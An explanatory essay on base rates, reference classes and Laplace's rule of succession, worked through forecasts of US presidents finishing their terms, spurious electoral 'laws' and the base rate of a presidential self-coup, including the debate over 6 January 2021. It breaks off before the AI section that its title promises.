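# Base Rates and Reference Classes for Technologies Without Precedent: From US Presidents to Advanced AI

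## Base rates, reference classes and the choice between them

A base rate is how often an event has occurred in a stated set of past cases, called the reference class. If 40 of the last 1,000 flights out of an airport left more than two hours late, the base rate of long delays is 4% and the reference class is those 1,000 flights. Base rates are easy to calculate and require no theory of why the flights ran late. Someone with a ticket for tomorrow can start from 4% and then ask whether tomorrow's flight differs from the rest. This gets harder when there are fewer similar cases, and it is hardest with a technology that nobody has built before, because it is unclear which past cases, if any, resemble it.

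### The outside view and the inside view

Psychologists distinguish the outside view, which is forecasting from the record of similar cases, from the inside view, which is forecasting from the particulars and causes of the case at hand. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) make the standard argument for the outside view in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*. They hold that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, so they base their forecasts on plans and scenarios and are too optimistic.

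Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo's main illustration is one of Kahneman's own projects. In 1976 he was working with a team in Israel on a high-school curriculum about judgment and decision making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long the team would need to hand a complete draft to the Ministry of Education, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how long other teams had needed from the same point. By Kahneman and Lovallo's account, the expert said that about 40% of those teams had given up, and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. The expert also rated his own team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway, and the draft took about eight years.

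Oddly, the expert already knew all this. In a later account, *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman names him as Seymour Fox, a dean at the Hebrew University, and adds that Fox's own first estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's. Fox had never connected what he knew about other teams with his forecast for this one.

The story is weak evidence because it concerns one project and the statistics came from one man's memory. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the forecast "surely a fluke" and argues more generally that a well-chosen class shows roughly where the answer lies, and sometimes shows that the inside view is far off. Experiments give better support. *Planning Fallacy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a study by the psychologist Roger Buehler and colleagues in which Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline. They finished one day before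 it, which is when they had said they finished similar work in the past.

Kahneman and Tversky (1977) argue in *Intuitive Prediction* that plans mislead partly because many unlikely mishaps can each cause a delay. A building goes up on time only if no delivery is late, no strike breaks out and the weather holds. If ten independent mishaps each have a 7% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is 52%. People do not intuitively combine small risks in this way, but the record of finished buildings already includes the delays caused by strikes and storms.

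A forecaster who uses a base rate can still take account of what is special about the case. Kahneman and Tversky propose a way to combine the two, using the example of a publisher forecasting a book's sales. The average book in the category sells 4,000 copies, but an editor who likes the manuscript expects 12,000. The editor also thinks that, given two manuscripts, he would pick the better seller 80% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky turn that into a rough measure of predictability, 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, which is zero for an editor who does no better than chance and one for an editor who is never wrong. The corrected forecast moves 0.6 of the way from the average to the editor's estimate, which gives 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. They note that nobody had yet evaluated the procedure systematically.

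Kahneman and Tversky also raise an objection that matters a good deal for new technologies, which is that a forecaster who always pulls estimates towards the average will almost never predict an outcome beyond anything seen before. They accept this, but reply that anyone who tries to predict the rare exception will also predict many exceptions that never happen, and that in most situations this is the worse mistake. That seems right for a publisher with hundreds of titles, but less clearly so for a single event whose consequences would be far greater than the harm from a false alarm. Even then, it may be better to prepare for a 2% chance than to pretend that it is 50%.

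### One event, many reference classes

Kahneman and Tversky point out that a forecaster usually has several categories to choose from, though the publisher's example used only one. Suppose a novelist's three earlier books sold about 15,000 copies each, while the average hardcover novel sells 4,000. The new book belongs to both classes, and both are sound, but the average for one is nearly four times the average for the other. The large class gives a good estimate of the spread of outcomes but includes thousands of books that have little in common with the new one. The author's own books are the more natural comparison, but there are only three of them, and sales of the next one could easily fall outside their range. Kahneman and Tversky suggest that books on the same topic might be the best compromise, which would give a third estimate.

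One event belongs to many reference classes, which give different base rates. This is called the reference class problem. The English logician John Venn described it in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. He imagined that nine out of ten Englishmen who live in Madeira are harmed by it, while nine out of ten consumptives who live there benefit. Both statistics could be true, but for John Smith, a consumptive Englishman, the first is a reason to stay away and the second is a reason to go.

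In the twentieth century, the German philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach proposed in *The Theory of Probability* that we use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This rule works when classes nest inside one another, as with all drivers, young drivers, and young drivers in one city. It fails in Venn's example because neither Englishmen nor consumptives are the narrower class, since each group includes people the other lacks. Consumptive Englishmen would be narrower than both, but perhaps nobody has counted them. Narrowing further eventually leaves only John Smith, and because he has not yet gone to Madeira, that class has no outcomes to count. The need for reliable statistics also brings back the publisher's trade-off, because the more closely cases resemble the one at hand, the fewer of them there are.

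Philosophers long treated this as a defect of frequentism, the view that a probability simply is a frequency in a class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the rival views inherit it:

- On the classical view a probability is a share of equally possible cases. The share depends on how one divides up the cases.
- On the logical view it is the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis. "He is English" and "he is consumptive" support different conclusions about John Smith.
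- On the propensity view it is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome. Someone has to say which features belong to the set-up.
- On the subjective view it is a person's degree of belief. If the only demand is that beliefs be consistent with one another, no reference class comes in, but then a person may ignore every record and still commit no error. Once the subjectivist asks beliefs to follow frequencies, the question of which frequencies returns.

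Hájek grants that some accounts of probability escape the reference class problem, but he regards them as "no-theory" theories because they leave it obscure why anyone should let probabilities guide action. He proposes treating conditional probability as the basic notion. The probability that Smith benefits given that he is English and the probability that he benefits given that he is consumptive are then two different quantities, and they no more conflict than his height and weight do. Hájek thinks this dissolves the puzzle about what probability is, but he concedes that a practical puzzle remains, since Smith still has to decide which of the two numbers to act on.

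According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, a paper on machine-learning systems that make many individual predictions, purely statistical tools can keep the reference class problem small across the whole set of predictions, though they cannot solve it for one individual. This helps an insurer, who makes predictions about many people, but not somebody asking about one new technology.

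The choice of class therefore needs a judgment about which similarities matter, and that judgment draws on beliefs about causes, which brings back the inside view. *Multitudinous outside views*, an essay for forecasters who habitually start from base rates, suggests that if the choice is subjective, it may be "inside-views all the way down". That goes a little too far, since some choices are much worse than others. Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician who teaches forecasting at Berkeley, gives an example of a bad one in *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021). An article before the 2016 US election placed Donald Trump in a class of candidates who are good with the media but "could never be president". Because that definition assumed the outcome being forecast, no member of the class had ever won, so the article's author began at 0%, then went up to 3% because Trump was polling well.

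### The rule of succession

Suppose we have chosen a reference class in which the event has never happened. Dividing zero by the number of cases gives a probability of 0%, which is absurd after three cases and still too confident after thirty. The usual fix is the rule of succession, a formula that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century. Its derivation is short, and each step relies on an assumption.

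Each case is a trial, and each occurrence of the event is a success, even if the event is unwelcome. If every trial has the same chance *p* of success and nobody knows *p*, the forecaster needs a prior, which is a probability held before taking the evidence under discussion into account. Laplace chose the uniform prior, which treats all values of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so *p* is as likely to lie between 0 and 0.01 as between 0.50 and 0.51.

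Next comes the record. If *p* were known, the probability of one particular sequence with *s* successes in *n* trials would be

p^s × (1 − p)^(n−s).

Bayes' theorem tells the forecaster to weight each value of *p* by this expression: values that make the record likely gain, and the rest lose. The chance of success on the next trial is the mean of *p* under the new weights. Written out, and with every integral running from 0 to 1, it is

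∫ p^(s+1) (1 − p)^(n−s) dp ÷ ∫ p^s (1 − p)^(n−s) dp.

Zabell (1989) gives the same ratio in his study of the rule. Both integrals have a known form. For whole numbers *a* and *b*, the integral of p^a (1 − p)^b is a! b! / (a + b + 1)!. The upper integral is therefore (s+1)! (n−s)! / (n+2)! and the lower one s! (n−s)! / (n+1)!. Almost everything cancels in the division, and what remains is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

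The formula is easy to remember as the frequency a forecaster would get by adding two virtual observations to the record, one success and one failure. In Steinhardt's example, a person has been late to both of your first two meetings. Their on-time record is zero out of two, and adding the virtual pair makes it one out of four, so the chance that they are on time for the third meeting is 25%.

Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. Five thousand years of sunrises give odds of about 1,826,200 to 1 that the sun will rise tomorrow. People mocked him for this, a bit unfairly, since the formula is meant for someone who knows only the number of past sunrises, and he added that the odds are far greater for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons.

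### The Jeffreys prior

With no trials, the rule gives a probability of 1/2, which is a strange starting point for many events. Tom Davidson's report on the arrival of human-level AI, published by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, emphasizes the problems this causes and replaces the 50% with a lower first-trial probability. The Jeffreys prior, named after the British statistician Harold Jeffreys, is a milder change that keeps the starting point but gives it less weight. It puts more probability near 0 and 1 and less in the middle, which, as Davidson remarks, fits the idea that many events are almost certain to happen or almost certain not to. It adds half a virtual success and half a virtual failure, so the estimate becomes (s + ½) / (n + 1) and real data outweigh the prior sooner.

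The table compares the two priors for an event that has never occurred. The last two columns give the chance that it occurs at least once if the record doubles in length. For the uniform prior, this chance is n / (2n + 1).

| Record | Next trial, uniform prior | Next trial, Jeffreys prior | Within as many trials again, uniform | Within as many trials again, Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 10 | 1/12 = 8.3% | 0.5/11 = 4.5% | 48% | 29% |
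| 0 in 100 | 1/102 = 0.98% | 0.5/101 = 0.50% | 50% | 29% |

Both estimates for the next trial fall roughly tenfold from the first row to the second, while the ratio between them rises from 1.8 to 2. More data usually bring estimates based on different priors closer together, and that would happen here if the event sometimes occurred. After 20 successes in 100 trials, for example, the two estimates would be 20.6% and 20.3%. But if the event never occurs, the choice of prior still changes the estimate by a factor of two, however many trials there are.

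The last two columns may be more surprising. Someone who uses the uniform prior and has watched for a century without seeing the event must give it about an even chance of happening in the next century. The same arithmetic makes the event certain to happen eventually. This is also true of the Jeffreys prior, because neither prior assigns any probability to *p* being exactly zero. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a rule that allows for the event never happening, which matters for an invention that may turn out to be impossible.

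### Why the order of the cases must not matter

The formula uses only the number of trials and the number of successes. Ignoring the order of the results is legitimate only if the order carries no information, a condition known as exchangeability. For example, three trials with two successes can come out as success-success-failure, success-failure-success or failure-success-success. If a forecaster considers these orders equally probable, and does the same for every other number of trials and successes, the trials are exchangeable for that forecaster. The Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson defined the condition in 1924 as the "Permutation-Postulate", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Problem of Induction*.

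Exchangeability differs from independence. If sunrises were independent outright, we could learn nothing about tomorrow's from past ones. Laplace assumed that they are independent once *p* is fixed, which the philosopher John Norton identifies as a necessary step in the calculation. Each sunrise is then still evidence about *p*. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti later proved that treating an endless series of trials as exchangeable is equivalent to reasoning as if there were a constant unknown chance with some prior over it. The derivation therefore assumes exchangeability in its first line, where it posits a constant chance.

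The rule of succession assumes that trials are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter, and it is easy to find cases where this assumption fails. Suppose one machine runs for five days and then breaks down on each of the next five, while another breaks down every second day. Both have five breakdowns in ten days, so the rule gives each a 6/12 chance of breaking down tomorrow. No mechanic would accept that estimate for either machine, because the order of the breakdowns matters. Order also matters in research, since each year's work builds on the last, so a field's sixtieth year is not exchangeable with its first. A forecaster can sometimes fix this by counting something other than years, or by starting the count later. Steinhardt asks how far back one should go to estimate the chance of military conflict between France and the United States, and whether the naval war the two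 countries fought at the end of the eighteenth century should still count. Excluding that war implies that those years are not exchangeable with ours.

### What "unprecedented" can mean

People use the word for at least three situations, and base rates cope with them unequally well.

Sometimes an event has had many opportunities to happen but never has. If a ferry line has made 20,000 crossings without a sinking, there are trials to count, so the rule of succession applies directly and gives a 1 in 20,002 chance of a sinking on the next crossing.

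When a technology has no earlier cases, any base rate has to come from other technologies. Before the first ferry, for example, there were no crossings to count, so *n* was zero and the rule would return only the prior. Kahneman and Tversky mention the cost of developing a novel product as a problem of this kind, and they suggest changing the quantity to be forecast. Costs in dollars are hard to compare between a drug and a jet engine, but percentage overruns are much easier to compare, because planners are too optimistic about both for the same reasons. Kahneman and Tversky still hold that some questions are "essentially unique", such as the date of an effective cure for leukemia. But even that question may have a reference class, since one could ask how long it took to cure other diseases once researchers had begun serious work on them, though the resemblance would be looser.

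Sometimes an outcome can arise through a new mechanism, a causal process that produced none of the past cases in the record. For example, a town with a hundred years of fire records might wire its houses for electricity for the first time. The town has had house fires before, but faulty wiring has never started one. The old rate still covers fires from candles and chimneys, but it carries no information about the wiring. A long record can do more harm here than a short one, because a large *n* makes the estimate look firm even though there is no longer a reason to pool old years with new ones. Kahneman and Tversky describe a similar habit in experts, who tend to assume normal conditions without saying so and then protest that "all bets are off" when conditions change.

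All three cases presuppose that the forecaster can describe the event in advance. Zabell (1991), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, points out that the classical rules of induction, including Laplace's, start from a fixed list of the kinds of thing that may turn up, and that real observers often have no such list. In 1838, the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan modified Laplace's model to address this. His version gives some probability to a new kind of thing turning up, but it can't be used to predict what that thing will be.

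### Risk and deep uncertainty

Under ordinary risk, nobody knows the outcome, but everyone concerned knows the probabilities well enough. Roulette is a pure example, and life insurance is close to one. Under deep uncertainty, the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or probabilities.

Neither a lack of precedent nor a short record by itself makes a question deeply uncertain. Nobody had landed on the Moon before 1969, but engineers agreed on the mechanics of getting there and could test most of the parts. If two forecasters accept that ten trials are exchangeable and disagree only about whether to use the uniform or the Jeffreys prior, they will estimate 8.3% and 4.5% respectively, a gap that most decisions can tolerate. But if they disagree about whether those trials belong in the record at all, or whether a new mechanism has taken over, the formula doesn't limit how far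 apart their estimates can be. Averaging the two estimates then hides the disagreement that a decision maker most needs to hear about. For this reason, some decision methods don't require a single agreed probability.

Confidence is a poor guide to which situation one is in. Kahneman and Tversky report that when people give a range that they are 98% sure contains some quantity, such as the population of a country, the true value typically falls outside it more than 25% of the time, rather than the expected 2%. Weather forecasters who gave ranges for the next day's temperature were right about as often as they claimed. Kahneman and Tversky attribute this to forecasters seeing the same patterns repeatedly and learning the next day what followed. They also found that people were more overconfident when they knew less. The true distance fell outside respondents' ranges 28% of the time for New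 Delhi to Peking and 15% of the time for London to Tel Aviv, although the two distances are nearly equal. Respondents gave wider ranges for the less familiar pair, but not nearly wide enough.

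## Will a US president complete the term?

Reference classes cause problems even for questions without deep uncertainty. The US presidency has existed since 1789, everyone agrees on what counts as leaving it early, and all the early exits fit in a short table. Jacob Steinhardt opens *Base Rates and Reference Classes* by asking, as of 3 November 2021, how likely it was that Joe Biden would be president on 1 November 2024. He estimated the probability in several ways and got figures from 84% to 92%.

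### Four estimates

By the time Steinhardt wrote, 58 presidential terms had begun and ended. In 49 of them, the president who began the term also finished it, which gives a base rate of 84%. These are the nine exceptions:

| President | Year of exit | Days into the term | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Henry Harrison | 1841 | 31 | Natural death |
| Zachary Taylor | 1850 | 492 | Natural death |
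| Abraham Lincoln | 1865 | 42 (second term) | Assassination |
| James Garfield | 1881 | 199 | Assassination |
| William McKinley | 1901 | 194 (second term) | Assassination |
| Warren Harding | 1923 | 881 | Natural death |
| Franklin Roosevelt | 1945 | 82 (fourth term) | Natural death |
| John F. Kennedy | 1963 | 1,036 | Assassination |
| Richard Nixon | 1974 | 566 (second term) | Resignation |

Biden had already served 288 days. Five of the nine presidents in the table (Harrison, Lincoln, Roosevelt, McKinley and Garfield) left before that point in a term, so Steinhardt removed those terms. Presidents completed 49 of the remaining 53, or 92%. The 84% was a reasonable estimate for inauguration day, and the 92% also takes into account the ten months Biden had served since. The question ends eleven weeks before the term does, but this doesn't change the estimate because no president has left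 in the last eleven weeks of a term.

Neither count adjusts for Biden's age, which was 78. According to the actuarial tables Steinhardt consulted, about 5.1% of American men that old die within a year. The chance of dying within three years is therefore 1 − 0.949³, or roughly 15%, which leaves about an 85% chance of survival. This reference class is very large, but it consists of ordinary men, who are mostly poorer than Biden and at little risk of assassination.

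Steinhardt's last estimate takes the ways of leaving office one at a time and adds up their probabilities:

- **Natural death, 10.5%.** Rich people live longer, so he multiplied the 15% by 0.7.
- **Assassination, 3.5%.** Assassins ended four of the 58 terms, or 7%, but only Kennedy's murder came more than 288 days into a term, which would give 1.7%. Steinhardt picked a number in between.
- **Everything else, 2%.** One president in 58 terms has resigned, and he put the chance that the presidency itself would cease to exist, through a coup or an invasion, at under 1%.

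The total is 16%, so Biden had an 84% chance of staying in office. The first estimate was also 84%, but only by coincidence, since it was for a typical president over a full term rather than an old one over three years. In the earlier version of *Base Rates and Reference Classes*, which Steinhardt posted on LessWrong, the total was 14.5% and the answer was 85.5%. The difference comes entirely from the adjustment for wealth, which he first estimated as 0.6 by looking at a graph. A footnote in the book derives 0.7 from the death rates of men near the top and bottom of the income scale.

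These answers put Biden's chance of leaving early at between 7.5% and 16%. The highest is about twice the lowest, which would matter to the vice president or to someone insuring against an early departure. The difference is harder to notice when the answers are given as chances of completing the term.

### Terms, people or years

Steinhardt counted terms, but he could have counted people or presidencies. Before Biden, 44 people had been president and nine had left early, so 80% had never done so. Counting presidencies also gives 80%, although Grover Cleveland then appears twice because his two terms were not consecutive. Both figures are correct, but they describe whether a president ever leaves early, over a career that might last one month or twelve years, rather than whether a president completes a particular term. The nine vice presidents who took over all served out the terms they inherited,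 so counting each president's time in office within a term as a separate case gives 58 completions in 67 cases, or 87%.

The base rate can also be calculated per year. Steinhardt (2022), in *Combining Forecasts*, a later lecture from the same course, counts eight deaths in office in 233 years, or 3.4% a year. Including Nixon's resignation raises the rate to 3.9%. Over the three years left in Biden's term, that gives an 11% chance of leaving office early and an 89% chance of completing the term.

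The choice between 89% and 92% depends on whether the early part of a term is more dangerous. Counting by years spreads the risk evenly and gives 89%, while Steinhardt gets 92% because five of the nine exits came in the first 288 days of a term. Three of those five were Lincoln, McKinley and Roosevelt, who had each already been president for more than four years. A second or fourth inauguration seems unlikely to put a president in fresh danger, so the cluster is probably mostly luck and 89% seems the better figure, at least before any adjustment for age. The same applies to assassinations. An even spread would give about 5% for Biden's remaining three years, compared with about 2% if only Kennedy's case counts, and Steinhardt compromises on 3.5%.

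A mislabeled unit changed Steinhardt's forecast more than any of the disagreements about which reference class to use. In his 2024 slides, also called *Base Rates and Reference Classes*, he labels the 15% chance of death as a yearly rate, although it was his figure for three years. He lowers it to 9% to account for wealth, as in the earlier post, and then scales it up to cover 34 months, which gives 25%. His final answer falls to 69.5%. With the correct yearly rate, the same steps give about 86%.

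### How thin the record gets

Nine exits is a small sample, and dividing it by cause leaves only four natural deaths, four assassinations and one resignation. If Nixon had finished his term, the base rate for resignation would be zero. For that case, Steinhardt applies the rule of succession, which gives 1/47 for 45 presidents and no resignations. The rule starts from a 50% chance that George Washington would resign. Steinhardt thinks that is too high and would have started from 25%, which gives 1/49. Both estimates are about 2%, slightly more than the 1.7% from counting the one real resignation over 58 terms.

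When Steinhardt wrote, traders on the betting market PredictIt put the chance of Biden resigning before the end of his term at 22%, about thirteen times the base rate. Steinhardt admits that this confused him. The traders may have been worried about something specific to Biden, or the price may have been a poor estimate. Only one president has resigned in more than two centuries, which is a good reason to start with a low estimate but is almost no help in working out how much a president's age or unpopularity should raise it.

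To get more data, Steinhardt's *Combining Forecasts* adds leaders of Canada, the United Kingdom, France and Spain, and considers only deaths in office. The estimate depends on how far back the count goes, because no American, Canadian or British leader in it has died in office since 1970. Steinhardt makes up weights based on how similar each country seems to the United States, and gives the years since 1970 four times the weight of the full record. The weighted average is 0.8% a year. A more formal version adjusts the older figures downwards, assuming that leaders used to die in office more often, and gives less weight to noisier records. Its estimate is 0.64% a year.

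If the American risk had stayed at 3.4% a year, a run of 52 years without a death would still happen about 16% of the time, so the quiet period alone is weak evidence that the older record is out of date. Better medicine and tighter security are stronger reasons to think the risk has fallen. Adding other countries made the sample larger, but the new average leaves out Biden's age, which is the most useful fact about him. The average implies a 3% chance of death over four years for a typical leader, whereas the actuarial rate for a man of 78 is more than 5% in a single year.

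### What the outcome proves

Biden ended his re-election campaign in July 2024 but served all 1,461 days of his term. Every method in this section, including the one with the mislabelled death rate, had put his chance of completing the term above 50%.

If we score the methods on this one case, whichever gave the highest probability does best, so someone who had said in 2021 that presidents never leave early would have outscored them all. The result only slightly favours the method that gave 92% over the one that gave 84%. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely to be right should now favour the first by 52 to 48.

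*Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) estimates how long it takes to tell better forecasters of the presidential winner from worse ones. After one election, a forecaster who calls 75% of elections correctly has only a 37.5% chance of being ahead of a pundit who flips a coin, and a 12.5% chance of being behind. The forecaster needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of being ahead. Telling good forecasters apart takes much longer. If the favourite's true chance is always 89%, someone who always says 89% needs 2,588 years to be reliably ahead of someone who always says 85%. That gap is smaller than the one between Steinhardt's highest and lowest estimates, but of the same order, and presidential terms, like elections, come only once every four years.

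These calculations are optimistic because Grimmer and colleagues assume that elections are independent and that a forecaster's skill never changes. Breaking each election into state results helps less than expected, since a polling error in one state tends to appear in others. Actual results have been just as inconclusive. Forecasts based on polls came closer to the popular vote in 2008 and 2012 than the average forecast based on factors such as the economy, but did worse in 2016 and 2020. Over all four elections, the average error was 0.9 percentage points for the poll-based forecasts and 1.0 for the others.

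Results come in so slowly that people have to judge a presidential base rate mostly by how it was constructed. This is a problem partly because bad constructions aren't easy to spot.

### Laws from a few dozen elections

In October 2012, three weeks before the election between Barack Obama and Mitt Romney, Randall Munroe published "Electoral Precedent" in his webcomic xkcd. It has a panel for each of the 56 presidential elections held by then. In each panel, a commentator announces something that has never happened, and the caption names the candidate who then did it or the year it happened. No Catholic had won until Kennedy did, and no candidate had lost New Mexico and still won the presidency until Jimmy Carter did in 1976. By 1996, the precedent is that no Democratic incumbent without combat experience has beaten an opponent whose first name is worth more in Scrabble.

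*Electoral Precedent*, a page on the fan-run wiki explain xkcd, checks every panel of the comic and rates six of its 56 precedents false and three debatable. The joke works because the rest are true. Munroe ended with two rules that had always held but gave opposite predictions for 2012. Democratic incumbents never beat taller challengers, so Barack Obama would lose, and no nominee with a K in their first name had ever lost, so he would win. Obama won, and the K rule held until Kamala Harris lost in 2024.

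Chance alone can produce such rules. Suppose half of all candidates have a trait that has no effect on who wins. The chance that seven winners in a row all lack it is (1/2)⁷, or 1 in 128. Somebody who checks 500 unrelated traits of this kind should therefore find about four that none of the seven winners had, and has a 98% chance of finding at least one. Reporting only those traits makes coincidences look like a law.

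Rarer traits make this much easier. If one candidate in ten has a trait, the chance that seventeen winners in a row lack it is 0.9¹⁷, or about 17%, so 500 such traits would produce more than eighty laws. Seventeen is a realistic sample size. In The Christian Science Monitor's *The problem with predicting presidential elections*, from shortly before the 2016 primaries, Jack Pitney counts 57 presidential elections. Of these, 48 have reliable records of the popular vote, 20 have modern polls, and only 17 also have the economic data that many forecasting models need.

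Some of the comic's rules were based on even fewer cases. Before Kennedy, the major parties had nominated only one Catholic, Al Smith, who lost in 1928. "Quakers can't win twice" was based only on Herbert Hoover. In cases like these, the event has never happened mostly because hardly anyone has tried.

### The twenty-year curse

Deaths in office follow a more impressive pattern. The winners of the elections of 1840, 1860, 1880, 1900, 1920, 1940 and 1960 were Harrison, Lincoln, Garfield, McKinley, Harding, Roosevelt and Kennedy, and all seven died in office. Taylor is the only other president who did. According to legend, a Native American leader whom Harrison had defeated at the Battle of Tippecanoe put a curse on the office.

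The 22 people who won elections from 1840 to 1960 include all eight presidents who died in office. If those deaths had fallen among the 22 at random, the chance that all seven twenty-year winners would have died in office is about 1 in 21,000. The coincidence is remarkable, but somewhat less so than that figure suggests. There are five ways to pick every fifth election, which raises the chance to about 1 in 4,000, and people could have noticed other intervals or other misfortunes. The rule also counts Lincoln and Roosevelt, who completed the terms they won in 1860 and 1940 and died in later ones. If it required winners to die in the term they won that year, it would fit only five of the seven.

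The usual advice is to test a pattern on new cases, and this one held for a while. *Ripley's Believe It or Not!* drew attention to it in 1931, after five deaths, and the deaths of Roosevelt and Kennedy brought the total to seven. About one president in five had died in office by 1931, so the chance of two more in a row was roughly 4%. That is low, but so many superstitions circulate at any time that a few will hold by chance. The run ended with Ronald Reagan, who won in 1980 and survived being shot two months into his presidency. George W. Bush, who won in 2000, also left office alive.

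A forecaster in 2021 could have put Biden, who won in 2020, in the class of presidents who won in a twenty-year election. Seven of the previous nine had died in office, which would have given him a 78% chance of doing the same. This class is a poor basis for a forecast because there is no plausible way for the date of an election to cause a president's death. The arithmetic is still as sound as in any of Steinhardt's estimates, and the class is easy to define and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of Biden.

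### Donald Trump and the missing denominator

Steinhardt recommends using the simplest class available and adjusting only for objective and obviously important factors such as age, or averaging over many classes so that no single choice decides the answer. Both methods are meant to avoid classes that assume their own conclusion, like the one in the article that gave Trump a 3% chance in 2016. Once Trump had the Republican nomination, he belonged to a very simple class, major-party nominees. One of the two major-party nominees has won every presidential election since the 1850s, so a nominee about whom we know nothing else has a chance of about 50%.

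More careful forecasters were also misled, though more subtly. The Forward's *Nate Silver Says Trump More Likely Nominee Than Sanders* quotes Silver, the election forecaster, who put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at perhaps 8% or 10%. His reason was that no candidate like Trump had won one since the modern system of primaries and caucuses began in about 1972. Unlike the argument in the 3% article, his reasoning isn't circular. But by Pitney's count, the modern system had produced only eight real contests among Republicans and nine among Democrats. Pitney also finds no earlier contest in which a leading candidate was a billionaire and reality-television star. If so, candidates like Trump had never won because they had never run, and the seventeen contests can't be counted as seventeen failures by such candidates.

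Rules based on more cases did no better in 2016. When Republicans had no sitting president to renominate, they had usually chosen someone who had sought the nomination before, such as Reagan, George H. W. Bush, Bob Dole, John McCain or Romney. Mike Huckabee and Rick Santorum best fitted that description that year, but The Christian Science Monitor was already reporting that neither had enough support to appear on the main debate stage.

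Silver later told the public-radio producer WNYC Studios that the period from 1980 to 2012 sounds long but has only one election every four years. He had also relied on a causal theory that party leaders who opposed Trump so strongly would find a way to stop him. They didn't, and with so few past contests, he had little chance of discovering beforehand that the theory was wrong.

Age is a safer basis for adjusting a presidential forecast because actuaries have records of millions of other people's deaths, which show how the risk rises with age. Only four presidents have died of natural causes in office, far too few to show this.

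## Will a president seize power, and does AI change the odds?

None of the 45 people who have been US president has ended constitutional government and made himself a dictator. People often give this as a reason not to worry about the next president, and it is a fair place to start. Given zero cases in 45, the rule of succession puts the chance that the forty-sixth person will become a dictator at 1/47, or about 2%.

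Counting years gives nearly the same answer. After *n* years without a seizure of power, the rule gives a chance of (n+1)/(n+2) that the next year also passes without one, then (n+2)/(n+3) for the year after, and so on. Most of the terms cancel when multiplied, leaving (n+1)/(n+m+1) as the chance of *m* more years without a seizure. The presidency is 237 years old, so for a four-year term that chance is 238/242, and the chance of a seizure of power is 1.7%. The two figures differ because the average president has served a little over five years, not four.

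All of that 2% comes from the prior, and the Jeffreys prior would roughly halve it. The record does set a limit, because a constant risk of 2% a year would have had less than a 1% chance of producing 237 years without a seizure of power. But a risk of 0.5% a year, or 2% a term, would have had about a 30% chance of producing them, so we can't distinguish a 2% risk per term from no risk using the record alone. One of the 45 zeros is provisional, since Donald Trump's second term runs until January 2029.

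### Was 6 January 2021 an attempt?

No US president has succeeded in a self-coup, meaning an illegal seizure or extension of power by a leader who already holds office. Scholars disagree about whether to count 6 January 2021 as an attempt, when Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol to stop Congress from certifying Joe Biden's election.

Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze (2022) argue in *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt* that Trump attempted a self-coup after losing the 2020 election. Their definition requires that a chief executive coercively interfere with another branch of government to keep or expand power. They describe how Trump pressed Justice Department officials to allege irregularities, pushed state officials to reopen the count and lobbied his vice president to set the results aside. When these efforts failed, they write, he urged a crowd that included armed extremists to march on the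 Capitol.

Researchers at the University of Illinois's Cline Center, which keeps the largest global register of coups, took almost two years to reach the same view. Their definition of a coup has five criteria, and two days after the riot they thought the evidence on two of them was ambiguous. By the end of that January they had concluded that organized groups in the crowd meant to usurp Congress's authority, which made the riot an attempted coup. After witnesses had testified to a House committee, the Cline Center's *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022) also classified it as an attempted auto-coup (another word for a self-coup) because of Trump's part in it. According to the Illinois News Bureau, the register lists only one other auto-coup in North America since the Second World War, in Haiti.

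In *Why we don't call January 6 a coup* (2023), the political scientist Jonathan Powell, who helped build another widely used coup dataset, objects that coups target the incumbent, and Trump was the incumbent in January 2021. He adds that scholars did not use the word when Yahya Jammeh of Gambia and Laurent Gbagbo of Côte d'Ivoire tried to stay on after losing elections. Naunihal Singh, who also studies coups, argues in Good Authority's *Was the U.S. Capitol riot really a coup?* that Trump stirred up protesters as a private citizen might and did not use the state's security forces. The Maxwell School's *Was Jan. 6 an Insurrection?* (2022) quotes Matt Cleary, who finds "coup" a little too strong and prefers "insurrection".

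Much of this disagreement is about terminology. Powell himself describes Trump's plan as the "extraconstitutional maintenance of leadership", which is very close to the definition of a self-coup. He worries that people will draw the wrong lessons, because the usual advice on preventing coups is to strengthen the incumbent against challengers, which doesn't help when the incumbent is the problem. This is a good reason to exclude 6 January from a dataset of ordinary coups, but not from a count of presidents who tried to stay in power illegally. Singh's point is stronger. Pion-Berlin and colleagues agree with Singh that the armed forces never backed Trump, but they think this is why the attempt failed, not a reason to deny that he made one.

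If we count 2021 as an attempted self-coup, one attempt in 237 years gives a 3.3% chance of another in a four-year term. But the Cline Center's register begins in 1945, so nobody has judged the earlier years by the same standard. In 1861 Abraham Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the right of prisoners to challenge their detention in court, and disregarded a ruling by the chief justice that only Congress could do so. Few people would call this a self-coup, but it might meet the Cline Center's definition, which includes leaders who use "illegal or extra-legal means to assume extraordinary powers". Starting the count in 1945 avoids this problem, but it raises the estimate to 9%, because the one attempt then falls within 81 years.

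### Elected leaders in other countries

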